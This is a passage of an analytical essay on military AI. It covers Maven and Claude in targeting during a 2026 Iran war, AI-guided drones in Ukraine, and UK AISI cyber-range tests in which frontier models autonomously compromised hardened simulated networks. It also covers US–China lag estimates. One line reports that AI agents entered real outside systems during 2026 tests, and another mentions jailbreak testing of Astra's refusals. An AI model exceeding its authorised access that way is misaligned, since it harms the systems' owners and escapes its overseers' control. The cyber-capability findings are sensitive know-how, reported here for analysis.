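Even very good advice has to be accepted by people whose careers depend on the old way of fighting. Horowitz named fighter pilots as an example of an elite whose status can affect adoption. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that a pilot-centered culture made the US Air Force slow to adopt remotely piloted drones. The service can change, as it did in 2024 when it greatly increased funding for a new autonomous fighter, but that took decades. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, still think the Department of Defense needs to become more agile and innovative. Danzig says the department is already aware of AI and now needs to act on it.

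Soldiers also have to know when to trust an AI system. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) notes that members of the best small units can recognize each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that good staffs learn their commander's style over time. People will probably need time to develop a similar feel for a machine. Too much trust is also dangerous, as Scharre observes about fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

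The Nellis trial started with unusually good data because a vendor had already cleaned up the spreadsheets and made them consistent. In a real headquarters, the information might be on separate networks or held by someone who does not want to share it. Incentives can spoil data too. Scharre describes a Soviet computer system from the 1980s meant to predict an American surprise attack. Agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, fed the system worthless reports because they were judged by the information they collected, and a better algorithm would not have changed that incentive.

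AI is easiest to test when people can check the answer. An army can photograph a tank and see whether the software recognizes it, but it has no good set of surprise nuclear attacks on which to test a warning system. Daniels therefore suggested watching for two signs that AI was starting to change armed forces: dependable test methods and new doctrine that includes AI.

Physical production would limit even a force that had solved all its software problems. Weisiger expects each side to attack any weapon that gives the other a large advantage. Armies would therefore have to keep replacing their best equipment, and could do so only as fast as their factories could build it.

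## What has military use of AI shown so far?

Most of the public evidence on how AI performs in war comes from two conflicts. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American military staff used the Maven Smart System, the product of nine years of work, to help choose targets. In Ukraine, AI steers small attack drones over the last stretch of their flight, and pilots can learn to use it in about half an hour.

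### From drone video to a targeting system

In 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring AI into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch, so Cukor's team, soon known as Project Maven, had contractors train software to pick out vehicles and people in the footage. Google was the original AI contractor but left after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir then took over.

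Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that American forces had the first software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed. American helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

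Turning this software into a targeting system took much longer. In 2020 General Michael Kurilla told the XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", according to MeriTalk (2024). The corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practiced finding targets in sensor data, getting permission to attack, and passing the targets to a firing unit. They started with simple simulations and worked up to live ammunition.

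*Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco 2024), describes how soldiers and programmers developed the system together in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. When changing weather made the software worse at recognizing objects, soldiers noticed and worked with the programmers to improve it. At least 21 companies took part. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by whether the software met its planned milestones. Probasco calls the system "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". The exercises served much the same purpose as the Biggin Hill trials had for radar.

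Kurilla also fits Stephen Rosen's account of military innovation, in which a respected senior officer turns a new idea into specific tasks. When Kurilla moved to Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, he took elements of Maven with him, according to C4ISRNET. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These figures count people with access and don't measure how well they use the system.

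### Twenty people instead of two thousand

With Maven, about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell reportedly matched the performance of the American cell in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

The claim comes from Probasco's study, for which her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The interviewees are anonymous, and the study gives no figures for speed or accuracy to support the comparison. It also compares an exercise with a war. In the exercise, the 20 people had companies on hand to fix their software, and no real enemy was trying to deceive them. But even if the claim overstates the gain in efficiency tenfold, one person would still be doing the work of ten.

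Much of the saving may have come from connecting databases. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Cukor's estimate that staff once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If collecting data took no time, the same staff could do 33 times as much analysis, even without AI helping them analyze it. CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, people used to move targets by hand between eight or nine systems.

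### A thousand targets in a day

According to many accounts of the Iran war, AI helped the United States strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The figure seems to come from a CENTCOM fact sheet of 1 March 2026, covered in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). IANS's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites* quotes the fact sheet as listing "Targets Struck: Over 1,000".

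General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the number the next day and counted Israel's strikes separately. In his prepared remarks, in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets and did not mention AI.

The Washington Post then connected the number with AI, saying that the military had used Maven and Claude "in order to strike" 1,000 targets, according to a partial reprint in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Three unnamed people familiar with Maven described the system to the Post, which reported that it had suggested hundreds of targets, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. But OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S.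 campaign in Iran* turned the count of targets struck into a count of targets found by AI when it summarized the article as saying that the United States had used the system to "find and prioritize 1,000 targets".

The original figure measures how much American forces attacked in one day. It does not show how many targets AI found, whether they were the right ones, whether the strikes destroyed them, or how many the United States could have struck without Maven. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but gives no earlier count for comparison.

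Later CENTCOM totals suggest that the first day was unusual. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and its 6 April edition gives more than 13,000 in total.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | About 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14 to 38 | About 7,000 | 280 |

The daily pace fell by about 70 percent even though Maven was still running. The first day probably drew on a list that staffs had already prepared, and on aircraft and missiles that the United States had spent a month moving into place. AI may have helped prepare the list, but no published figure measures its contribution.

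By 2024 the XVIII Airborne Corps said it could pass a target in under a minute from the people who found it to the people who would attack it. At one target a minute, a single team could pass on 1,440 a day, more than the whole American force struck on the first day of the war in Iran. If the system worked that well there, the number of strikes depended mainly on aircraft, ammunition and good targets.

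### What did Claude add?

Claude was a late addition. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks, and Maven's image recognition was already years old by then. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on that helps staff use Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. The Wall Street Journal gave it a larger role, including "target identification", according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

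The only published estimate of how much AI speeds up military targeting comes from an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The official said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models such as Claude made it another five times faster. Nobody has published the measurements behind these numbers.

Claude was nevertheless hard to remove. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it hours before the strikes. The military kept using it because a replacement would take months to install. Staffs had therefore come to depend on Claude, but they might depend just as much on a tool that saved them only a little time.

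### Faster targeting and human judgment

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. The attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Early reports put the death toll at 175. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

A preliminary investigation found that the school had once been part of a neighboring military base. It was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The failure to recheck an old list seems more important than the speed of the first day, because analysts had at least nine years to correct the entry. Defense One concludes instead that targeting had become too fast for people to check the data, and fast software does give people fewer chances to catch such a mistake.

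In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay explain why AI might make human judgment more valuable. AI is good at prediction, which here means using data to estimate something uncertain, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. People must still decide which data to collect, which predictions to ask for and how to act on the results. When predictions become easier to make, an armed force makes more of them, so its people must make more of these decisions.

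If it takes an hour to check one proposed target properly, a targeting cell of 20 people working 12 hours each can check 240 a day. If AI proposes 1,000 a day, the cell needs 84 people or must check each target less carefully. So some of the staff no longer needed to find targets may have to move to checking them.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected opponents to respond by changing the problem the AI was good at solving. They warned that wars fought with AI could drag on, with unclear results and disputes over legitimacy. The Iran war has gone roughly this way. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that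 leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

But the United States has fought many indecisive wars without AI, and General LeMay made similar remarks about targets during the Korean War. Fast targeting was not enough to win in Iran, but the outcome there does not show that AI prolonged the war.

Evidence that AI makes strikes more accurate is also weak. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no sign that the Maven software reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so other causes of the rise in deaths can't be ruled out.

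### Drones that finish the flight themselves

Many Ukrainian pilots wear video goggles and fly small explosive drones into their targets by radio. Jamming can cut the signal just before the drone arrives. With terminal guidance, software on the drone recognizes the target and steers toward it without the radio link. Shashank Joshi told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that companies were building such systems for the last 100 to 300 meters of flight, and in some cases up to two kilometers.

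| How the drone reaches its target | Reported hit rate | Drones needed for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15–20% | 500–667 |
| Elite pilot with long training | 70–75% | 133–143 |
| AI guidance, about 30 minutes of training | 80% or more | 125 or fewer |

If an average pilot hits 20 percent of the time, a guided drone could cost four times as much as an ordinary one and still cost no more per hit. An elite unit would save few drones by using guidance. Guidance mainly helps an army by letting people with very little training get elite results, which matters when it is losing pilots faster than it can replace them.

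These numbers come from one journalist, Joshi, who got the unguided rates from pilots. The guided rate seems to come from the organizations building the systems, some of which want to sell them. It is also unclear which drones the guided rate counts. If 80 percent of the drones that switch to guidance hit their targets, but a quarter of all drones crash or lose their signal before that point, only 60 of every 100 launched would hit their targets. The figures are too old to describe the fighting in late 2026.

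Terminal guidance is a countermeasure to jamming, and defenders can respond to it. They can jam the drone before the software takes over. They can also hang nets over roads and fit cages to vehicles, as both armies already do against drones of every kind. Camouflage and decoys may also fool the software. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, describes an American test in which Marines hid in a cardboard box and approached an autonomous weapon undetected. Both armies also use drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which avoids jamming without any AI.

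Guided drones have not become the coordinated swarms that many people expected. Michael Horowitz pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview that drones communicate through signals that an enemy can jam or hack. An army that expects jamming may prefer to have one person oversee 50 drones that each find their own target.

### Which model do the two cases support?

| | Maven | Guided drones |
|---|---|---|
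| What AI does | Labels objects in images; Claude helps staff question the data | Keeps the drone on its target |
| What was already there | Satellites, secure networks and years of target files | Cheap drones, pilots and supply lines |
| What people changed | Put intelligence and operations staff on one system and practiced together | Shortened pilot training |

Terminal guidance supports part of the nuclear model because it was easy to field and needed little reorganization. Ukraine had already built a force around drones, as the United States had already built a bomber force in 1945. But the guidance improved one weapon and gave Ukraine nothing like the power of an atomic bomb. Russia can also copy it, and Horowitz suggested that Russia could put similar guidance in the long-range Shahed drones it fires at Ukraine. Terminal guidance seems to be a good example of the cheap, easily adopted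 innovation for which his theory had no main case.

Project Maven supports the blitzkrieg model better than the nuclear one. American forces fielded image recognition within a year, but they needed several more years of exercises and data work to build a targeting system that much of the military could use. Stanley said that the people running operations "reconstruct" the process around the new software.

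Even so, this was a smaller change than creating panzer divisions. Maven speeds up work that staffs already did, under existing Army doctrine, and it did not require a new kind of combat unit. Maven is closer to Britain's Dowding system for directing fighter aircraft.

The military use of Claude gives more support to the nuclear model. Claude was in use in a major war less than a year and a half after the plan to put it on classified networks became public. Once a military has the networks and trained users, it may be able to install a better AI model quickly. A country without them would first have to build the networks and train the users. Cyber operations may depend less on this preparation.

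Plummer thinks it is too early to reorganize armed forces around AI. He cites the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. The US Army had reorganized its divisions into five battle groups each to fight a war with tactical nuclear weapons, but the groups proved too small to fight for long, and the Army had to undo the change. This is another example of Kuo's point that innovation can weaken an armed force. Plummer considers AI's gains so far useful but evolutionary. The Iran war, which began two months after he wrote, does not contradict this, because Maven's main effect there was to speed up an existing job.

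### What nobody outside has measured

Nearly all the impressive figures on the performance of military AI come from officials, contractors or people who helped build the systems. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, Newsmax reported in April 2026. A fair test would give two staffs the same data and the same time, with AI available to only one, and compare how many wrong targets each chose as well as how fast each made decisions. A second test could switch off Claude and leave the rest of Maven running. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI cannot say whether the tools are making things better or worse.

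There has also been no war between equally strong militaries that both use frontier models. According to Caine, American forces had local control of the air in Iran within about 57 hours, and Iran does not build frontier models. Russia and Ukraine are better matched, but drone guidance software is much simpler than a frontier model. Maven's record in Iran is weak evidence of how well it would work after an equally strong enemy, such as China, cut or corrupted many of its data sources at once.

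## Can AI hacking be used without a new military organization?

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of its hardest hacking test. Two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network every time they finished a run, without human help. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

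Hacking is the best current test of the nuclear model because the weapon and the target are both software. A government with enough computers could run a thousand copies of a better AI model on the day it gets it, without building a factory, modifying an aircraft or training thousands of soldiers. If AI hacking still takes years of organizing to produce a military advantage, drones and missile defenses will probably take longer, because they also need hardware.

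### From three runs in ten to every run

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

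| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average 16 steps) |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial network | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
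| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave an earlier count for GPT-5.5 of only 2 completions in 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to rank models that close together. The December counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

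The Last Ones was an easy target. The attacker started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Zero Energy had much stronger protection, and according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its designers had not planted a route for the models to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the designers spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

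Even Zero Energy was easier than a well-run real network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, one important Windows protection was not running, and no security team was watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the center also thinks many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

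AISI estimates the speed of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks. It tracks the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. That revision raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but nobody can say by how much, because the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and the two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks.

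### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did. *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model to reach that level.

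A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included tests in which Astra got through the defenses of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that AI agents also got into real outside systems during tests in 2026.

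OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, with restrictions. The standard version refuses advanced hacking work, even demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's full abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, so other safeguards had to deal with the rest.

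These restrictions complicate the nuclear model, because a government that wants Astra's full abilities must get OpenAI's cooperation, steal Astra, build its own AI, or wait for models that anyone can download to catch up. AISI found in July that such models were four to seven months behind on hacking.

### What comes after the break-in?

The models in the Zero Energy test only had to gain control of one part of a company's network. A military commander might want an enemy radar to stop working for the 40 minutes when bombers fly past it, which requires several more things to go right.

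Somebody first has to choose the right target. An attack meant to delay an army might work against a railway's signals but not its ticket system, which mainly affects passengers. AI can help choose targets by reading stolen documents quickly. But an attack usually reveals that the attacker was inside the network, so officials must decide whether to disable it or keep spying on it, and intelligence agencies and commanders often disagree about which is more useful.

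Many of the most important military systems have no connection to outside networks, a precaution known as an air gap. Weisiger argues that even AGI could not reliably cross one. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, shows that an air gap can be breached. It apparently entered the plant on portable drives, so the operation depended on people as well as code. An AI model could write such software faster, but the attacker would still need a way to get it inside.

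Timing is harder for a hacker than for a bomber crew. A ready crew can usually take off when told to, but a hacker may have to break into the target's network months early and then stay hidden. Headquarters must tell the hackers when the attack will begin, so more people learn a closely guarded secret. If the attack is postponed, as Germany's attack in the West was 29 times, the hackers must stay hidden for longer.

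The commander also needs to know whether the attack has worked. A photograph can show that a bridge has fallen, but a computer that stops responding may be broken, unplugged or deliberately made to look broken. Before sending crewed aircraft past a radar, a careful commander would want confirmation from a satellite or from a plane listening for the radar's signals.

Access also disappears as defenders update software, replace machines and look for intruders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has access to 100 enemy systems and each month loses 10 percent of those it still has. After a year it has about 28 left (100 × 0.9¹²). AI could make it much easier to get back in, but somebody would still have to check constantly which systems were accessible. A hacking method can stop working the day the enemy installs an update, unlike an atomic bomb, which kept working after the enemy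 learned how it was made.

### The record in Ukraine

Russia has had years to practice cyberattacks on Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored the power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand at substations. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukrainian forces used. The attack was well timed, but Ukraine had other ways to communicate and soon added more. In December 2023, an attack cut off service from Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million subscribers, for several days without visibly changing the fighting at the front.

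Weisiger concludes that cyberattacks have been damaging but have never broadly disabled an enemy society, even in a war where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. He thinks hacking is the area where AGI is most likely to far outperform people, but that this would still fall far short of leaving an enemy defenseless.

AI may be able to do more than Russia's hackers did in Ukraine, because Russia had a limited number of skilled hackers. At the December price, a thousand successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $168,000, far less than the $3 million that Horowitz gives for one advanced American cruise missile. Real networks would cost more to attack, and most of the thousand successes might have no military value, but an attacker could try many more targets than Russia did. Ukraine had also learned from earlier attacks and had help from foreign companies, so a less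 prepared country might suffer more.

But Russia also had missiles, and replacing a destroyed transformer takes much longer than reinstalling a computer's software. A country that is openly at war can bomb a target instead of hacking it. Hacking may be more useful before a war, when bombing would start one, or against targets that missiles cannot reach.

Horowitz told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that people overestimate "magic cyber weapons" that can get into any network instantly. He said important networks are well protected and constantly tested, and that Stuxnet was very hard to carry out. He also thought people exaggerate the wider effects of a successful attack. Disabling one data center, for example, would not stop a country's AI work if others could take over. AISI's December results weaken his doubts about breaking in, since AI repeatedly did so despite strong protections, but do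 little to reduce his doubts about the wider effects.

Recent attacks on governments support the same conclusion. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Engadget says an AI-powered attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The outage was serious for people who depend on those services, but it fell far short of defeating a country.

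### Danzig's case for moving early

Richard Danzig told ChinaTalk in July 2025 that the first country to use AI well in cyber operations gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. That is a better reason to hurry than the hope of a decisive blow. The country can repair its own software before anyone attacks it, or place hidden access in a rival's systems to deter an attack. Danzig does not expect either to end the contest, because both sides will keep adapting.

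Using a lead in AI hacking to repair one's own systems seems safer than using it to gain hidden access to a rival's. Hidden access deters a rival only if the rival suspects it exists, but that suspicion will lead the rival to search for it. A rival that finds the access during a crisis may conclude that an attack is about to begin.

A slow organization can lose much of a temporary advantage before using it. If a country has a six-month lead in hacking models but spends five months getting permission to run its model on secret networks, it has one month to use the model there before a rival catches up, assuming the rival can use its own model as soon as it has one.

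Danzig blames the Pentagon's neglect of cyber operations partly on its structure. The Army, Navy and Air Force each seek money and promotions for their own kind of warfare, but no service does this for cyber operations. The United States has had a Cyber Command since 2010, but when Danzig spoke, the existing services supplied its people. He wants civilian leaders to work with officers who already favor change, because those officers cannot move money between services. His proposal combines Posen's emphasis on civilian pressure with Rosen's emphasis on senior officers.

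A country with a cyber command and strong intelligence agencies could probably use AI hacking quickly, even without the reforms Danzig wants. It already has spies, information about enemy networks and people who can plan operations. A country without such organizations could still steal data or disrupt companies, but would find it much harder to support a military campaign.

### Who can repair software faster?

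The same models can find flaws for defenders. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes engineers using frontier models to look for security mistakes in the institute's own systems. Defenders were supposed to get a head start when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, but GPT-5.5 nearly matched its hacking ability within about a month. Axios reported that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

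Finding a flaw does not repair it. In this invented example, an attacker and a defender discover the same flaw on the same day.

| Step | Without AI | With AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker develops a working attack | 30 days | 1 day |
| Defender writes a repair | 5 days | Less than an hour |
| Defender tests and installs the repair everywhere | 20 days | 20 days |
| Result | Safe with 5 days to spare | Exposed for about 19 days |

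AI speeds up both attackers and defenders, but defenders end up worse off because installing repairs takes as long as before. Somebody has to check that the repair will not break other software, find every affected machine and agree when to switch each one off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organizations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also wants them to disconnect old systems they cannot repair or monitor. The Centre acknowledges that none of this advice is new, which suggests that many organizations knew what to do and had not done it.

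OpenAI's restrictions on Astra may slow defenders further. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company accepts the restrictions will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair flaws. Wider access would help organizations that can install repairs quickly, but it could also give attackers more time to exploit those that can't. Armed forces depend on ports, railways and power companies that they do not command, so a cyber command cannot make most of the repairs these organizations need.

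## How would a lead in AI differ from the atomic monopoly?

During the atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union had no bombs. No country has such a monopoly in AI, because Chinese companies already have powerful models. An American lead means having a better model than China's, as if the Soviet Union had always had bombs a year behind America's.

### How long is the lead?

Many comparisons measure open-weight models. Their developers let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, so how far open-weight models lag is also a rough guide to how far China lags.

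The estimates below come from Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress), CAISI (the US government's AI testing center), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Source | Who trails whom | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly | Soviet Union behind the United States | 49 |
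| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | The same, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models | About 8 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models behind Western ones | Up to 9 |

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, near the top of AISI's range.

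Part of the disagreement is about method. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress.

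The real lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

Business Today (2026), however, quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points are only about 5 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

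Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. In 41 attempts to turn a known flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best American models did so about 20 times. A country could therefore match its rival in one military use of AI and be well behind in another.

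A seven-month lead is about a seventh as long as the atomic monopoly, but it would be a bigger advantage if AI progress sped up. If AI-accelerated research made the best models improve four times as fast while China stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow from 8 points to about 33. A gap of 33 points is roughly the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three years apart.

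*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI-accelerated research probably wouldn't produce a lasting lead. Returns to technological research usually diminish, and hardware and electricity would eventually limit even a very capable AI. Rivals would also catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. This is a good argument against a permanent lead, but a brief lead might still matter if a war began during it. However, if the leader were slow to field the new technology, rivals could catch up first, as with the tank.

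### What can a rival copy?

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet industry still had to make the plutonium. A spy who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product. Arbel and Tokson think AI models are easier to steal than nuclear secrets were, because the models are stored in private companies' networked data centers rather than at classified government sites.

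A rival can also learn a lot without stealing anything. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Every government also learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, but the Soviet Union took four years to test one.

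A more direct method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation lets Chinese companies make up half of that lead, but this share is uncertain because the institute had little evidence.

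American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. These figures are the companies' own assessments of their defenses. Rivals can also still learn from what a model does openly. When Claude writes software, for example, the customer sees the code and can test whether it works. Even if the defenses stopped distillation, a lead of 13 months would be about a quarter as long as the atomic monopoly.

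### Are advanced chips the new plutonium?

Like plutonium, advanced chips are physical, scarce and very hard to make. Arbel and Tokson generally expect AI knowledge to spread quickly, but they accept that leads in the machines that make advanced chips have lasted for decades. These leads depend on factories and practical experience, which a rival can't download. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese companies could not have kept up without American help.

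But a company with too few chips can still train a weaker model, whereas a country with too little plutonium can't build a plutonium bomb at all. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds a little over three months, so halving China's computing power would lengthen the American lead by only about three months.

Chips are also harder than plutonium to keep from a rival, because a Chinese company can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) has delayed new models because it has less access to chips. The controls may also encourage China to replace American chips, since DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips made by China's Huawei.

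### How many copies can a country run?

The United States had only two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, and each new one needed more uranium or plutonium. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack. The last column assumes that those prices would hold for a very large order.

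| Model | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | About 11,800 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | About 21,700 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | About 840,000 |

An attacker who can afford many tries can partly make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, in one of ten tries, while the best American model completed it in seven. If Kimi K3's real chance is 10 percent and each try is independent, 12 tries give it a 72 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders, and extra tries do little for a task the model cannot do at all.

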